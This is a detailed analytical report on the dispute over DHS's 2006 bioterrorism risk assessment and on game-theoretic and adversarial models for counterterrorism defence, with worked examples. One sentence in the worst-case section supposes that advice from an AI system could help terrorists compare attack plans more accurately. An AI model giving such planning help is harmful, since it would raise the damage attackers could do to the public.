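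The poll shows that the committee could not claim a consensus against PRA. It shows little about the 2006 assessment, because the seven did not necessarily know it and were therefore asked about PRA and event trees in general. Ezell and von Winterfeldt also defined PRA broadly enough to include decision trees, one of the committee's proposed remedies, so a specialist could endorse PRA in this sense and still agree with the committee about almost everything. Bier and Haimes's objection to exclusive use was very close to the committee's. Von Winterfeldt also had a tie to the assessment, since he directed a DHS-supported research centre that was helping Battelle improve the next edition.

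### Whether the probabilities survive a new defence

Even if DHS was right and the analysts' probabilities fully reflected how attackers think, those probabilities might not stay valid when the defences change.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt replied that every probability is conditional on what the analyst currently knows, and that an analyst can reasonably start from current defences and terrorist intentions. They saw no fundamental difference between terrorism and engineering in this respect. But they added that once someone introduces a new defence, it is "important and necessary" to reassess the probabilities. In doing so, they conceded the second premise of the committee's argument, at least for anyone using the model to choose defences.

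The size of the problem depends on how far attackers move. For attacks that do equal harm, the risk after a new defence is the sum, over all paths, of

P(attacker chooses the path, given the new defence) × P(path succeeds, given the new defence)

A model with fixed choice probabilities updates the probability of success on each path but not the probability that attackers choose it. In the earlier example, attempts succeed with probability 0.10 on path one and 0.08 on path two. Analysts who have thought carefully about the attackers' goals estimate a 70% chance that they choose path one and a 30% chance that they choose path two, so the risk per attempt is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.094. A new defence then cuts the probability of success on path one to 0.01.

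| Attackers' response to the defence | Risk afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (the old 70/30 split) | 0.031 | 67% |
| Most switch, giving a 10/90 split | 0.073 | 22% |
| Those who preferred path one give up | 0.024 | 74% |

The 70/30 split was a good estimate when the analysts gave it, and it already included everything they knew about adaptation. It still overstates the benefit of the defence threefold if most attackers switch, and slightly understates it if they give up. Ezell and von Winterfeldt's example was of attackers giving up. They cited a study which found that equipment to protect airliners from portable missiles would strongly deter attackers from using such missiles, and they noted that decision trees had been very useful for analysing this effect.

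DHS could in principle consult the analysts again for every proposed defence, or ask them in advance what attackers would do if the country adopted it. That works for a handful of options, but ten defences that can each be adopted or not make 1,024 combinations. The elicitation process that Battelle planned for 2008 needed at least two sessions, probably one to two weeks apart, for a single set of judgements. A model that computes the attacker's choice can evaluate the combinations automatically, although its results depend on assumptions about the attacker's goals and knowledge. DHS had serious objections to the assumptions in the committee's proposed models.

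The argument for the analysts' judgement therefore holds for ranking threats under present defences, which is what DHS's customers had asked for. James Petro of the White House Homeland Security Council told the committee in August 2006 that he was satisfied with the product. But the president's directive had called for assessments that would guide investment, and the argument does not hold for estimating how much a new defence would help.

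### Errors and other objections

The committee also said that mathematical and statistical mistakes had "corrupted results". DHS searched the draft for such mistakes and found three possible ones. It accepted one of them, the formula for repeated attacks, as an error. DHS said this error had not affected the published results, which is nearly correct.

The second candidate was how Battelle sampled the probabilities of several options. According to DHS, the committee thought that Battelle had sampled each option separately, so the probabilities might not sum to 1. Battelle used yes-or-no splits, which guarantee that they do. The published National Academies chapter acknowledges this but still objects that the procedure does not properly capture how the probabilities depend on each other. By the committee's own reasoning about averages, the sampling method can't have changed any agent's average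 risk, though it could have affected the error bars.

The third was Latin hypercube sampling. The committee doubted that it had made the estimates more precise, and DHS admitted that it had not checked whether 500 samples were enough to guarantee this. DHS argued that the estimates were still unbiased, in which case the worst outcome was some avoidable noise.

DHS therefore had the stronger case on the arithmetic. "Corrupted results" is a strong phrase for one formula whose effect nearly cancelled out, a disagreement about error bars, and an unverified gain in precision. But the argument about attackers does not depend on these points, because a model without errors would still have used fixed probabilities for attackers' choices.

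DHS said the committee had reviewed the wrong model for its tenth recommendation, which called the model of how disease spreads too complex for the available data. The recommendation drew on a February 2007 briefing about possible changes for 2008. The 2006 assessment had used that type of model for only the six contagious agents and a different one for the other 22. DHS also printed passages of the draft beside an email from Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had attended part of the briefing. The wording is nearly the same, and the draft did not credit him. Lipsitch had warned in the email that he had "only an hour's exposure to the work".

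DHS said that the eleventh recommendation, to measure more kinds of economic and environmental harm, was about scope. It said the same of more than a third of the recommendations, although the committee's task was to review the method. It correctly pointed out that the committee had approved DHS's plans for economic modelling in its interim report. Leaving out indirect costs makes an assessment less complete, but it is a weak reason not to use the estimates of deaths.

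Outsiders could not settle these arguments because the assessment was classified. DHS noted that the peer reviewers of the committee's report could not read it either. They had to rely on the committee's description, which DHS disputed.

### Why the verdict hardened

The National Research Council committee explained that the written assessment and further meetings had "significantly changed" its overall view. DHS replied that the committee had known about the main problems from the start, and that its leaders had received the written assessment before the interim report came out.

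DHS and the committee date the interim report differently. According to DHS, Parnell and another member, Gerald Brown, had copies and time to read them during a visit to Battelle on 3 October 2006. Security records show that DHS sent copies to both men and to the National Academies on 16 October. DHS says this was at least three months before the interim report, which it dates to early 2007. The committee says it issued the report electronically in November 2006, which would make the gap a few weeks. Footnotes in the National Research Council report show that the committee last consulted several web pages on 1 November 2006, so it was still working on the text after DHS had sent the copies.

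Both accounts could be true, since two members had seen the assessment but the full committee had not yet studied it. But the lack of a written report does not explain the change on the most important issue. The committee said in the interim report that the briefings had presented the methodology in adequate detail, and it already regarded static probabilities as insufficient. It also noted in a footnote that normalising hides the size of the risk. Even the faulty formula had come up during the October visit.

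Two other differences explain more of the gap between the verdicts. DHS had first asked whether the method was an adequate foundation for the risk analysis it wanted to develop. A method can be a reasonable foundation and still be unfit for deciding how to spend money, so the two verdicts do not strictly contradict each other. DHS could also fairly answer that nobody had asked for the second verdict. The charge for the final report called for improvements to the method, and none of its six items covered whether officials should use the results.

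DHS had agreed with the committee's interim recommendations, but when the committee finished its deliberations in May 2007, it had not learned of enough progress to make those recommendations unnecessary. Its report appeared 16 months later. By then DHS had done much of the work for the 2008 edition, including the wider economic analysis, and was understandably annoyed that the committee had judged a version it was already replacing.

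### After the final report

In *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, a web page last updated on 2 October 2008, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in future editions of the assessment, which it planned to produce every two years. It posted its technical review alongside the committee's report.

For the 2008 edition, DHS planned to consult a wider group of experts, train them in giving probabilities, and include attacks on agriculture and indirect economic losses. According to DHS, experts would see their judgements displayed as probability distributions during the session and could revise them. The changes to elicitation were improvements, but attackers' choices remained inputs. The committee had wanted to drop the stage covering repeated attacks, but DHS moved further from that position. It stopped calculating the number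 of successful attacks from a formula and asked intelligence analysts for it directly, which turned an output into an input. DHS left the committee's longer-range proposals, such as exploring other kinds of model, for consideration from the 2009 fiscal year.

The method also spread to chemical and radioactive threats, which the committee advised against. A directive that President Bush issued in January 2007 required DHS to produce an integrated assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by July 2008, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted at the time. The committee published its advice two months after that deadline.

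The argument moved to the journals in 2010, when Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three co-authors published an article in *Risk Analysis* with the same title as their technical note, "Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk". One co-author, Steven Bennett, had managed the assessment for DHS. The five argued that terrorism risk analysis was so new that no single method was likely to be enough, and they defended using PRA as one of several approaches. Brown and another committee member, Anthony Cox, answered them in 2011.

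In 2010, a different National Research Council committee reviewed risk analysis across DHS. It found that, apart from the work on natural disasters, none of the department's methods was yet adequate to support decisions, because their validity and reliability were untested. In 2012, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how DHS used its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear assessments and recommended that the department give its officials more specific guidance on using them.

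## Models that compute the attacker's choice

To calculate an attacker's choice instead of asking experts for its probability, an analyst has to specify what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and what each option would achieve. The committee that reviewed the 2006 bioterrorism assessment included three such models in its final report. One of its members, David Banks, also worked with David Rios Insua and Jesus Rios on a fourth, called adversarial risk analysis. The models differ mainly in how much they assume the attacker knows.

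| Model | Inputs | What the attacker knows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorist decision model | Probabilities of chance events, harm from each path | Everything the analyst knows about the odds and the harm | The most harmful plan and its expected harm |
| Three-level model | Costs of defences, damage for each pair of defence and attack, effects of mitigation | The defender's investments and all the damage estimates | The best investment and the worst attack against it |
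| Game with uncertain payoffs | Ranges for the cost of each pair of defence and attack | The costs, but in the basic version not the defender's choice | How often each defence comes out best |
| Adversarial risk analysis | Ranges for the attacker's goals and beliefs | Only what the attacker believes, which may be wrong | A probability for each attack |

### The bioterrorist decision model

The committee's Bioterrorist Decision Model keeps most of the 2006 event tree but makes four changes listed in the National Research Council report. Every stage at which the attacker chooses becomes a decision node, where the attacker takes the option with the highest expected damage from that point on. Experts give a single probability for each chance event, with no range around it. The model drops the stages for how often groups start attacks and whether they attack again. Each path ends with a simple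 random model of the consequences.

The analyst draws the tree from the attacker's point of view. Interdiction by the authorities remains a chance event because the attacker cannot be sure of avoiding it.

The analyst solves a tree like this by working backward from the end, taking the average at each chance event and the maximum at each of the attacker's choices. Suppose an attacker chooses option A or B, has to get past interdiction, and then chooses one of two targets. The expected deaths at the two targets would be 100 and 60 after A, and 50 and 40 after B. The chance of getting past interdiction is 0.5 with A and 0.9 with B.

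At the last choice, the attacker would take the target with 100 expected deaths after A and the one with 50 after B. The chance of getting past interdiction is 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, so A gives 0.5 × 100 = 50 expected deaths and B gives 0.9 × 50 = 45. The attacker therefore starts with A. If better interdiction lowers the chance for A to 0.3, A gives only 30 expected deaths, so the attacker switches to B and expected deaths fall from 50 to 45.

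When the analyst changed one number, the attacker's first choice changed too. In this calculation, the harm at the end of a path can also affect the choice at its beginning, which was not possible in the 2006 tree.

The model treats the attacker's choice as all or nothing. Before the improvement, A was worth only slightly more than B, but the model has every attacker choosing A. If the true chance of getting past interdiction with A were 0.44 instead of 0.5, every attacker would choose B. Analysts can look for such near-ties by varying the inputs, and the committee pointed out that commercial decision-tree software has tools for this. Because the model also leaves out the stage for the frequency of attacks, its result is harm per attack, which would not reflect a defence that discourages groups from starting at all.

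The decision tree optimises only for the attacker. To compare defences, the analyst changes the probabilities to reflect each defence and solves the tree again.

### Invest, attack, mitigate

The three-level model in Brown, Carlyle and Wood's *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments* also computes the defender's choices. The defender invests first. The attacker sees the investment and chooses the most damaging attack. The defender then uses whatever the investment paid for to limit the damage. Officer students and faculty at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Brown, Carlyle and Wood work, had already used similar models in more than a hundred studies of vulnerable infrastructure.

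In symbols, the expected damage is

z* = min over w, max over x, min over y of [ Σ D(d,a) w(d) x(a) − Σ M(d,a,m) x(a) y(d,m) ]

Here d is a defence strategy, a is an attack and m is a mitigation activity, such as distributing a vaccine after an attack. D(d,a) is the expected damage from attack a against strategy d before any mitigation, and M(d,a,m) is the amount by which activity m at full strength would reduce it. The defender sets w(d) to 1 for the chosen strategy and 0 for the others. The attacker sets x(a), the probability of each attack, and these probabilities sum to 1. Finally, the defender sets y(d,m), the share of effort that goes to each mitigation activity, within the resources that the chosen strategy provides. The two sums run over all combinations of their indices.

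The published example has three attacks and three investment options, which cost 2, 3 and 5. The defender can buy one option or certain pairs. Expected damage before mitigation is:

| Strategy | Cost | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option 1 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Option 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Option 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Options 1 and 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
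| Options 2 and 3 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

With a budget of 3 and no mitigation, the defender buys option 2. Attack 2 then causes the most damage, 8. Option 2 also makes two mitigation activities possible. One would reduce the damage from attacks 2 and 3 by 1 each, and the other would reduce the damage from attack 2 by 2. If the defender divides the effort equally between them, attack 2 causes 8 − 0.5 − 1 = 6.5 and attack 3 causes 7 − 0.5 = 6.5. Attack 1 would cause only 6. The attacker's best response is to choose attack 2 or attack 3 with equal probability, for an expected damage of 6.5.

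| Budget | Best strategy | Damage without mitigation | Damage with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Option 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | Option 2 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 5 | Options 1 and 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

Without mitigation, spending 2 on option 1 achieves nothing, because the attacker can still cause damage of 10 with attack 1. An analyst who gave each attack a fixed probability of one third would have calculated that damage falls from 10 to 7.3. Spending 8 on options 2 and 3 is no better than spending 5 on options 1 and 2, because attack 1 would still cause damage of 5, which mitigation would not reduce.

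Standard software cannot solve a problem that alternates between minimising and maximising, so Brown and colleagues convert it into one minimisation. They use duality, a result in linear programming that lets them rewrite a minimisation as a maximisation with the same answer. After two such conversions, the defender's problem is to find, within the budget, the lowest damage ceiling that no attack can exceed. A second calculation finds the attacker's best response.

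For very large problems, they suggest an algorithm that resembles a war game. In their example, where the budget is large enough for any strategy, the defender does nothing at first and the attacker causes damage of 10 with attack 3. Having seen only attack 3, the defender buys options 2 and 3, which with mitigation would cut the damage from that attack to 2. The attacker switches to attack 1 and causes damage of 5. The defender then buys options 1 and 2 instead and divides the mitigation effort. The attacker can now cause damage of at most 3.5, and the defender cannot reduce the damage further, so the algorithm stops.

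Experts would estimate each side's resources and capabilities, and how quickly various activities would use them up, instead of how likely an attacker is to choose each option. Brown and colleagues say that the experts in 2006 had already explained their probabilities in terms of resources and capabilities before converting them into a few classes such as "likely". The model still needs a damage estimate for every pair of defence and attack, and Brown and colleagues write that without such estimates, "we have no business doing risk analysis."

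Brown and colleagues assume that attackers see the defensive investments, because a programme large enough to protect a whole country is hard to hide. Mitigation is easier to hide. If it reduced the damage from every attack by the same percentage, hiding it would gain nothing, because the same attack would still do the most damage, and they would advertise it in the hope of deterring attackers. If it worked much better against some attacks than others, they would probably conceal it, because an attacker who did not know about it might choose an attack that the defender could handle well.

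Even on its own assumptions, the model tends to overstate the damage, because the attacker can choose a mixture of attacks and the defender has to divide the mitigation effort without seeing which attack has occurred. In the example with a budget of 3, a defender who saw the attack first would use whichever activity worked best against it, and the damage would be 6 from any of the three attacks, compared with 6.5 in the model.

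The gap could be much larger for the full bioterrorism tree. Brown and colleagues had no method for solving even three alternating stages of all-or-nothing decisions, let alone 18, so they allowed fractional decisions, which let them reorder the stages and combine all of the attacker's choices into one. The National Research Council report says this combining involves "no loss in generality", which is true once the decisions are fractional. However, making them fractional can lose a great deal, and Brown and colleagues warn that the resulting bounds may be "extremely weak".

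They give two examples. A roadblock stops a truck whatever it is carrying, so a model loses little accuracy by having the defender decide on roadblocks without knowing the cargo. A vaccine works against a particular disease, so a modeled defender who must choose one before learning which disease the attacker has released will do much worse than a real defender.

### A game with uncertain payoffs

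The first two models use a single figure for the expected damage from each combination of choices. Experts are usually unsure of these figures, and a small change can alter which defence is best. In *Combining Game Theory and Risk Analysis in Counterterrorism*, Banks and Anderson draw the figures at random many times and count how often each defence is best.

The example concerns one contagious disease and uses information available in June 2002. The attacker can choose no attack, one small attack, or coordinated attacks on several cities. The defender has four options: stockpile vaccine; stockpile vaccine and add a surveillance system to detect outbreaks; do both and vaccinate key personnel; or vaccinate nearly everyone in advance. A table gives the defender's total cost for each of the 12 combinations, with deaths converted to money.

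Banks and Anderson asked specialists for a best estimate and a range for each cost. With no attack, for instance, the stockpile involves a fixed $512 million contract and public health infrastructure costing $940 million, give or take $100 million. Some components appear in several cells, so if a random draw makes the stockpile unusually expensive, it does so for every defence that includes one. Drawing each cell separately would have ignored this dependence.

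Banks and Anderson generated 100 tables and solved each one in two ways. The minimax criterion selects the defence whose most costly possible attack costs the least. The solution can also be a random mixture of defences. This criterion requires no attack probabilities. The expected-cost criterion multiplies each cost by the probability of that attack given the defence, and selects the defence with the lowest total. Banks and Anderson tried three sets of attack probabilities. If the country only stockpiled vaccine, the chance of some attack was 5% in the baseline set, 30% in the pessimistic set and 2% in the optimistic set. Stronger defences generally lowered this chance.

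| Defence | Minimax wins | Expected cost, baseline | Expected cost, pessimistic | Expected cost, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile vaccine | 9 | 96 | 15 | 100 |
| Add surveillance | 24 | 2 | 29 | 0 |
| Also vaccinate key personnel | 26 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Vaccinate nearly everyone | 41 | 2 | 16 | 0 |

The two criteria rank the defences in nearly opposite order. Under minimax, the defender prepares for the costliest attack, which favours vaccinating everyone. The baseline probabilities assign at least 95% to no attack, which favours the cheapest preparation. No defence was the minimax choice in a majority of cases, and Banks and Anderson suggest that this might explain why the public debate was so divided.

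Neither criterion fully solves the problem of the attacker's choice. Basic minimax assumes that each side chooses without knowing what the other has done, and Banks and Anderson concede that this is unrealistic when a government has debated its plans in public. In the expected-cost version, the attack probabilities change with the defence, as they should, but analysts have to supply them, and the results depend heavily on the values they choose. Moving from the baseline to the pessimistic set reduces the stockpile's wins from 96 to 15.

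Banks and Anderson acknowledge that their interviews with specialists were short and their inputs are rough. They value a human life at $750,000 in one part of the calculation and $2.86 million in another. A more serious limitation for path switching is that the table includes only one disease, so the model does not cover an attacker who responds to mass vaccination by using another disease or a truck bomb. They warn that looking for a solution within such a narrow problem can be "completely misleading".

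Their method is useful for how it handles uncertainty about costs. The National Research Council's committee liked that it shows threats of nearly equal size, which a single table of averages can hide. The committee also noted that nobody yet knew how long the method would take to run on a problem of realistic size.

### Random events compared with choices

Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the committee, continued the work with two colleagues at West Point. In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) used an illustrative bioterrorism problem with notional data to compare the usual approach, which treats attackers' decisions as chance events, with a model in which the defender chooses, then the attacker, then the defender again. Parnell reported in a Newswise press release, *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, that treating the attacker's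 decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may understate the total risk.

A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose an attacker has three options with expected harm of 40, 50 and 90, and experts give them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if chosen | 40 | 50 | 90 | |
| Probability from experts | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
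| Contribution to risk, as chance events | 28 | 10 | 9 | 47 |
| Contribution to risk, if the attacker maximises harm | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Option 3 moves from last place to first, and the total almost doubles.

An average can never exceed the largest number in it. So if two models use the same estimates of harm, a model in which the attacker always chooses the largest will give a risk at least as high as one that averages them, whatever the data. Parnell and colleagues' comparison therefore gives an idea of how much the assumption can raise an estimate, but it is not evidence that real attackers maximise harm.

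Fixed probabilities can overstate or understate the value of a defence. If a defence halves the harm from option 3 to 45, the total in the chance-event model falls from 47 to 42.5, or about 10%. An attacker who maximises harm would switch to option 2, so the risk would fall from 90 to 50, or 44%. Fixed probabilities understate the defence's value here because the experts thought that attackers would rarely choose option 3.

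Parnell and colleagues wanted to keep probabilistic risk assessment for attackers' capabilities, the vulnerability of targets and the consequences of attacks. They objected to estimating the probabilities of attackers' decisions, which they said "will not increase our security".

### The worst-case objection

DHS had already objected to what it called worst-case planning, the assumption behind the committee's decision tree and three-level model. An attack of this kind involves many complicated steps, and the most harmful choices are often not the obvious ones. An attacker would have to know, early in a plan, which choice would be worst for the defender many stages later. DHS pointed out that the US government had spent a decade developing models of the consequences and still could not always predict them. It doubted that even the most technically competent terrorist group would have comparable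 models.

DHS also thought that terrorists' objectives were too complicated to reduce to a formula. In its view, a model should use the consequences that attackers *perceive*, since those drive their choices. But nobody had data on what terrorists expected each possible attack to achieve, and the government already found it hard to track what they did.

Real and perceived consequences can differ greatly. Suppose an attacker believes that one option would cause harm of 100 and another 60, when the true figures are 20 and 80. The attacker chooses the first option and causes harm of 20. A model that assumes the attacker has perfect knowledge predicts the second option, with harm of 80.

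The National Research Council report calls the three-level model "very conservative" because the defender has to protect against the worst possible set of attacks, but adds that this is what good management does. It cites a captured al-Qaeda manual as evidence that at least one group wanted to do as much damage as possible. The report argues that if attackers have some other goal, the defender will do better than the model predicts.

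The committee's argument holds for the *level* of risk. An attacker who makes mistakes, or wants something other than maximum harm, cannot do more harm than one who chooses perfectly from the same options. The calculation therefore gives an upper limit, provided that the damage estimates are right and the list of attacks is complete, since an attack missing from the list could do more harm.

The argument is weaker for deciding what to buy. In the three-level example with a budget of 3, option 2 is the model's solution, with damage of 6.5 after mitigation. Suppose that attackers always use attack 2, perhaps because it is the only one they understand. Option 2 with the best mitigation would then leave damage of 6, while option 1 would leave 5 and cost less. Damage would still be below the ceiling, as the committee said, but the defender would have bought the more expensive and less effective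 option.

DHS's objection also applies to its own method. An intelligence analyst who estimates how likely terrorists are to choose an option, based on their goals and the possible consequences, must assume something about how terrorists see those consequences. If there are no data on perceptions, the analyst lacks them too. Evidence of groups' past behaviour helps until a new defence changes the conditions, and then the analyst has to guess how the attacker will see that defence.

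The worst case is more realistic when attackers can judge their options well. DHS was describing the groups of 2008. Anything that helped attackers compare plans more accurately, including advice from an AI system, would bring the consequences they perceive closer to the real ones and make the committee's models more realistic.

### Simulating an attacker's decision

An analyst "can choose to represent terrorist decisions as defender uncertainties or as attacker decisions", according to *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011). Adversarial risk analysis combines the two. It models the attacker as making a decision in pursuit of a goal, and treats that decision as uncertain because the defender is unsure about the attacker's goals and beliefs.

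The method has an advantage over standard game theory because it does not require common knowledge. Standard game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's goals and beliefs, and knows that the other side knows its own. Versions for players with private information still assume that both sides start with the same probabilities for what that information might be. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides try to hide what they know.

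They give an example in which the government must decide whether to put undercover marshals on all flights, while terrorists decide whether to attempt a hijacking. Neither side sees the other's choice. The government's own estimates are:

| | Chance a hijacking succeeds | Value to government if it succeeds | Value to government if there is no successful hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 0.1 | 0 | 80 |
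| No marshals | 0.8 | 10 | 100 |

If terrorists attempt a hijacking, marshals are worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 to the government, and having none is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. If they don't, marshals are worth 80 and having none is worth 100, because marshals cost money. The government therefore needs the probability of an attempt to decide whether to use marshals.

To get it, the government describes the attackers it might face. It thinks there is an 80% chance that they belong to class I and a 20% chance that they belong to class II. For each class, it gives ranges for how much the attackers value a successful hijacking, how much they value not attempting one, how likely they think success is with and without marshals, and how likely they think it is that the government has chosen marshals. A computer then draws one value from each range, works out what an attacker with those values would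 do, and repeats this 10,000 times.

Two invented draws for class I show what happens in each repetition. Both attackers value a failed attempt at zero.

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success | 90 | 70 |
| Value of not attacking | 15 | 20 |
| Believed chance that there are marshals | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Believed chance of success with marshals | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Believed chance of success without marshals | 0.8 | 0.6 |
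| Overall believed chance of success | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Expected value of attacking | 39.6 | 14 |
| Decision | Attack | Don't attack |

Both classes of attacker choose rationally, but they have different goals and beliefs. In Rios and Rios Insua's simulation, 84% of class I attackers and 39% of class II attackers attempted a hijacking. Weighting the classes gives an overall probability of an attempt of 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75. At that probability, the government's expected value is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them, so it should use them.

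Unlike a probability that an expert supplies for an event tree, the 0.75 is calculated, so the analyst can see where it came from and recalculate it if the government learns something new about the attackers. The analyst can also check how much the decision depends on it. Marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 0.31. The probability would be 0.39 even if every attacker belonged to class II, so the government does not need to know the mixture of classes to make this decision.

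If attackers can see the defence, the analyst runs the simulation separately for each possible defence. Suppose attackers A and B could see whether there were marshals. Attacker A would attack either way, since even with marshals an attack is worth 90 × 0.2 = 18, which is more than 15. Attacker B would attack only if there were no marshals. With these two draws, the probability of an attack would be 50% with marshals and 100% without them. The same procedure works for a choice among several attacks. It gives a defender the probability that attackers will take each path after each possible defence, which a fixed event tree lacks.

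Some earlier methods also modelled the attacker's goals. In one, by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema, the probability of each attack is proportional to its expected value for the attacker. If there are two attacks, worth 50 and 45, their probabilities are 53% and 47%. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximises expected value would always choose the first. In their method, the second attack gets a positive probability only because the defender may be wrong about what the attacks are worth to the attacker.

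### Where the attacker's beliefs come from

Adversarial risk analysis answers the first part of DHS's objection. The simulated attackers act on perceived consequences, and they can be wrong. The analyst can also give them goals other than killing as many people as possible.

Computing the attacker's choice does not supply the missing data. Even for a yes-or-no decision about hijacking, the government had to fill in eight small tables of values and probabilities, plus the weights for the two classes and several assumptions about beliefs. Experts who do not know what attackers think can give wide ranges instead of single numbers. This is more honest than assuming perfect knowledge, but someone still has to choose how to spread probability across each range, and that choice affects the answer.

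The hardest input to estimate is what the attacker expects the defender to do. Class I attackers consider the government's decision, so the government has to estimate how they see its problem, including how likely they think it considers an attack. This reasoning could continue forever, so Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information to add and use a distribution that expresses ignorance. In the hijacking example, they treat every value of the last probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. They then recommend checking whether the final decision depends on this guess. If it does, the defender needs more intelligence about the attackers before relying on the answer.

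A second example shows how much can depend on these beliefs. A defender protects two sites, and each site's probability of surviving an attack equals its share of the defender's resources. Each site starts with half the resources, but the attacker does not know this. The defender thinks the attacker overestimates site 1's share. The defender can move resources between the sites, and the attacker will see the move before choosing one site to attack.

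If the attacker knew the starting division, the defender's best policy would be to keep it, and either site would survive an attack with probability 0.5. In Rios and Rios Insua's simulation, the recommended policy is instead to move resources from site 1 to site 2, leaving 35% at the first and 65% at the second. The attacker, who still thinks site 1 is well protected, then attacks site 2 with probability 0.94. The attacked site therefore survives with probability 0.06 × 0.35 + 0.94 × 0.65 = 0.63.

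If the defender is right about the attacker's beliefs, the move raises the probability of survival from 0.50 to 0.63. But an attacker who had found out the true division would attack site 1, which would survive with a probability of only 0.35. The move is worthwhile as long as the attacker is more likely than not to choose site 2, so the figure of 0.94 does not have to be exact. A more cautious defender could use robust optimisation to look for a division that does acceptably well whether or not the attacker knows the true division.

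Rios and Rios Insua cite research on terrorist behaviour to defend the assumption that attackers choose rationally, and say that analysts could substitute another model of optimising behaviour without changing the method. They also think breaking the problem into parts helps with elicitation, because different specialists can estimate the attacker's goals, beliefs and chances of success. An analyst could combine this approach with red teams, which can reveal options or mistakes that a formal model leaves out.

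These models are still hard to apply to large problems. Rios and Rios Insua say that realistic cases could involve hundreds of possible decisions, and that eliciting the inputs and calculating the best choices would become intractable without simplification. In one published application, a single ship owner decides how to defend against pirates off Somalia. The 2006 bioterrorism tree, by contrast, had 12 attacker choices and millions of paths. Analysts would have to combine many of its stages before they could simulate the attacker's reasoning, and for each combination they would have to judge which differences between paths matter to an attacker.

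## Worked examples in which fixed probabilities mislead a defender

Because models of the attacker's reasoning are hard to build at full scale, a defender may prefer to keep fixed probabilities and accept some error. Brown and Cox used small invented examples to show how such errors arise, in reply to a 2010 article in which Ezell and colleagues defended PRA for terrorism. They argue that even if the defender's experts are well trained, unbiased and well calibrated, the defender can still protect the wrong place, because the attacker may act on information that the experts don't have.

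### An attacker who investigates before choosing

An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6. A successful attack kills 1 million people if the defender has not prepared for it. The defender can either guard heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or guard lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Neither defence changes the chance of success, which is all the attacker cares about, so the defender's decision does not affect the attacker's choice.

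If the attacker learns nothing more, the defender should guard only B. That saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while guarding both saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, but can learn nothing about A. With probability 0.6 the answer is yes and the attacker uses B. With probability 0.4 the answer is no and the attacker tries A, which succeeds three times in ten. The chance of a successful attack with A is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and the expected savings are:

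- Guarding only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives
- Guarding both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.12 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives

Guarding both now saves 36,000 more lives. Guarding B saves as many lives as the first calculation showed, but that calculation left out the attacks with plan A, so it gave 60,000 remaining deaths instead of the true figure of 180,000.

The estimated level of risk is off by a factor of three, but choosing the wrong defence loses only about 6% of the achievable savings. Even that loss depends on the invented numbers, since the two defences would tie if light protection left 250,000 deaths instead of 200,000.

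A defender needs to know only whether an attacker's research could change the attacker's choice, not everything the attacker might learn. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker whose research can only refine the odds. It would revise B's chance of success to 0.8 or 0.4, and A's to 0.35 or 0.25, with equal probability in each case. B's lowest chance is still higher than A's highest, so the attacker always chooses B and the defender is right to guard B alone.

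An event tree can give the right answer here, although Brown and Cox present the example as a failure of PRA. The analyst would enter a 0.6 chance that the attacker chooses B, with certain success, and a 0.4 chance that the attacker chooses A, with a 0.3 chance of success. Even an expert who ignored the research and kept the original chances of success would guard both plans if they gave A more than a 20% chance of being chosen. The mistake comes from assuming that the attacker is certain to choose the plan that looks best on the *defender's* information. A decision tree would contain the same mistake if it modeled an attacker who wanted only success and knew only what the defender knew.

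### Fewer attacks, but more successes

If the attacker can find out whether each plan will work, and uses A when both would, the chance of an attack with A is 0.3. The chance of an attack with B is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, since the attacker uses B only when A would fail and B would work. The total chance of an attack is 0.72. In the other 28% of cases, neither plan would work and the attacker does nothing.

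| What the attacker can learn | Chance of trying A | Chance of trying B | Chance of any attack | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little to matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Whether each will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Brown and Cox say the last case poses the lowest risk to the defender, because it is the only one in which the chance of an attack is below 1. They conclude that better information for attackers may reduce threats, and that a defender might deter attacks by revealing credible information about countermeasures.

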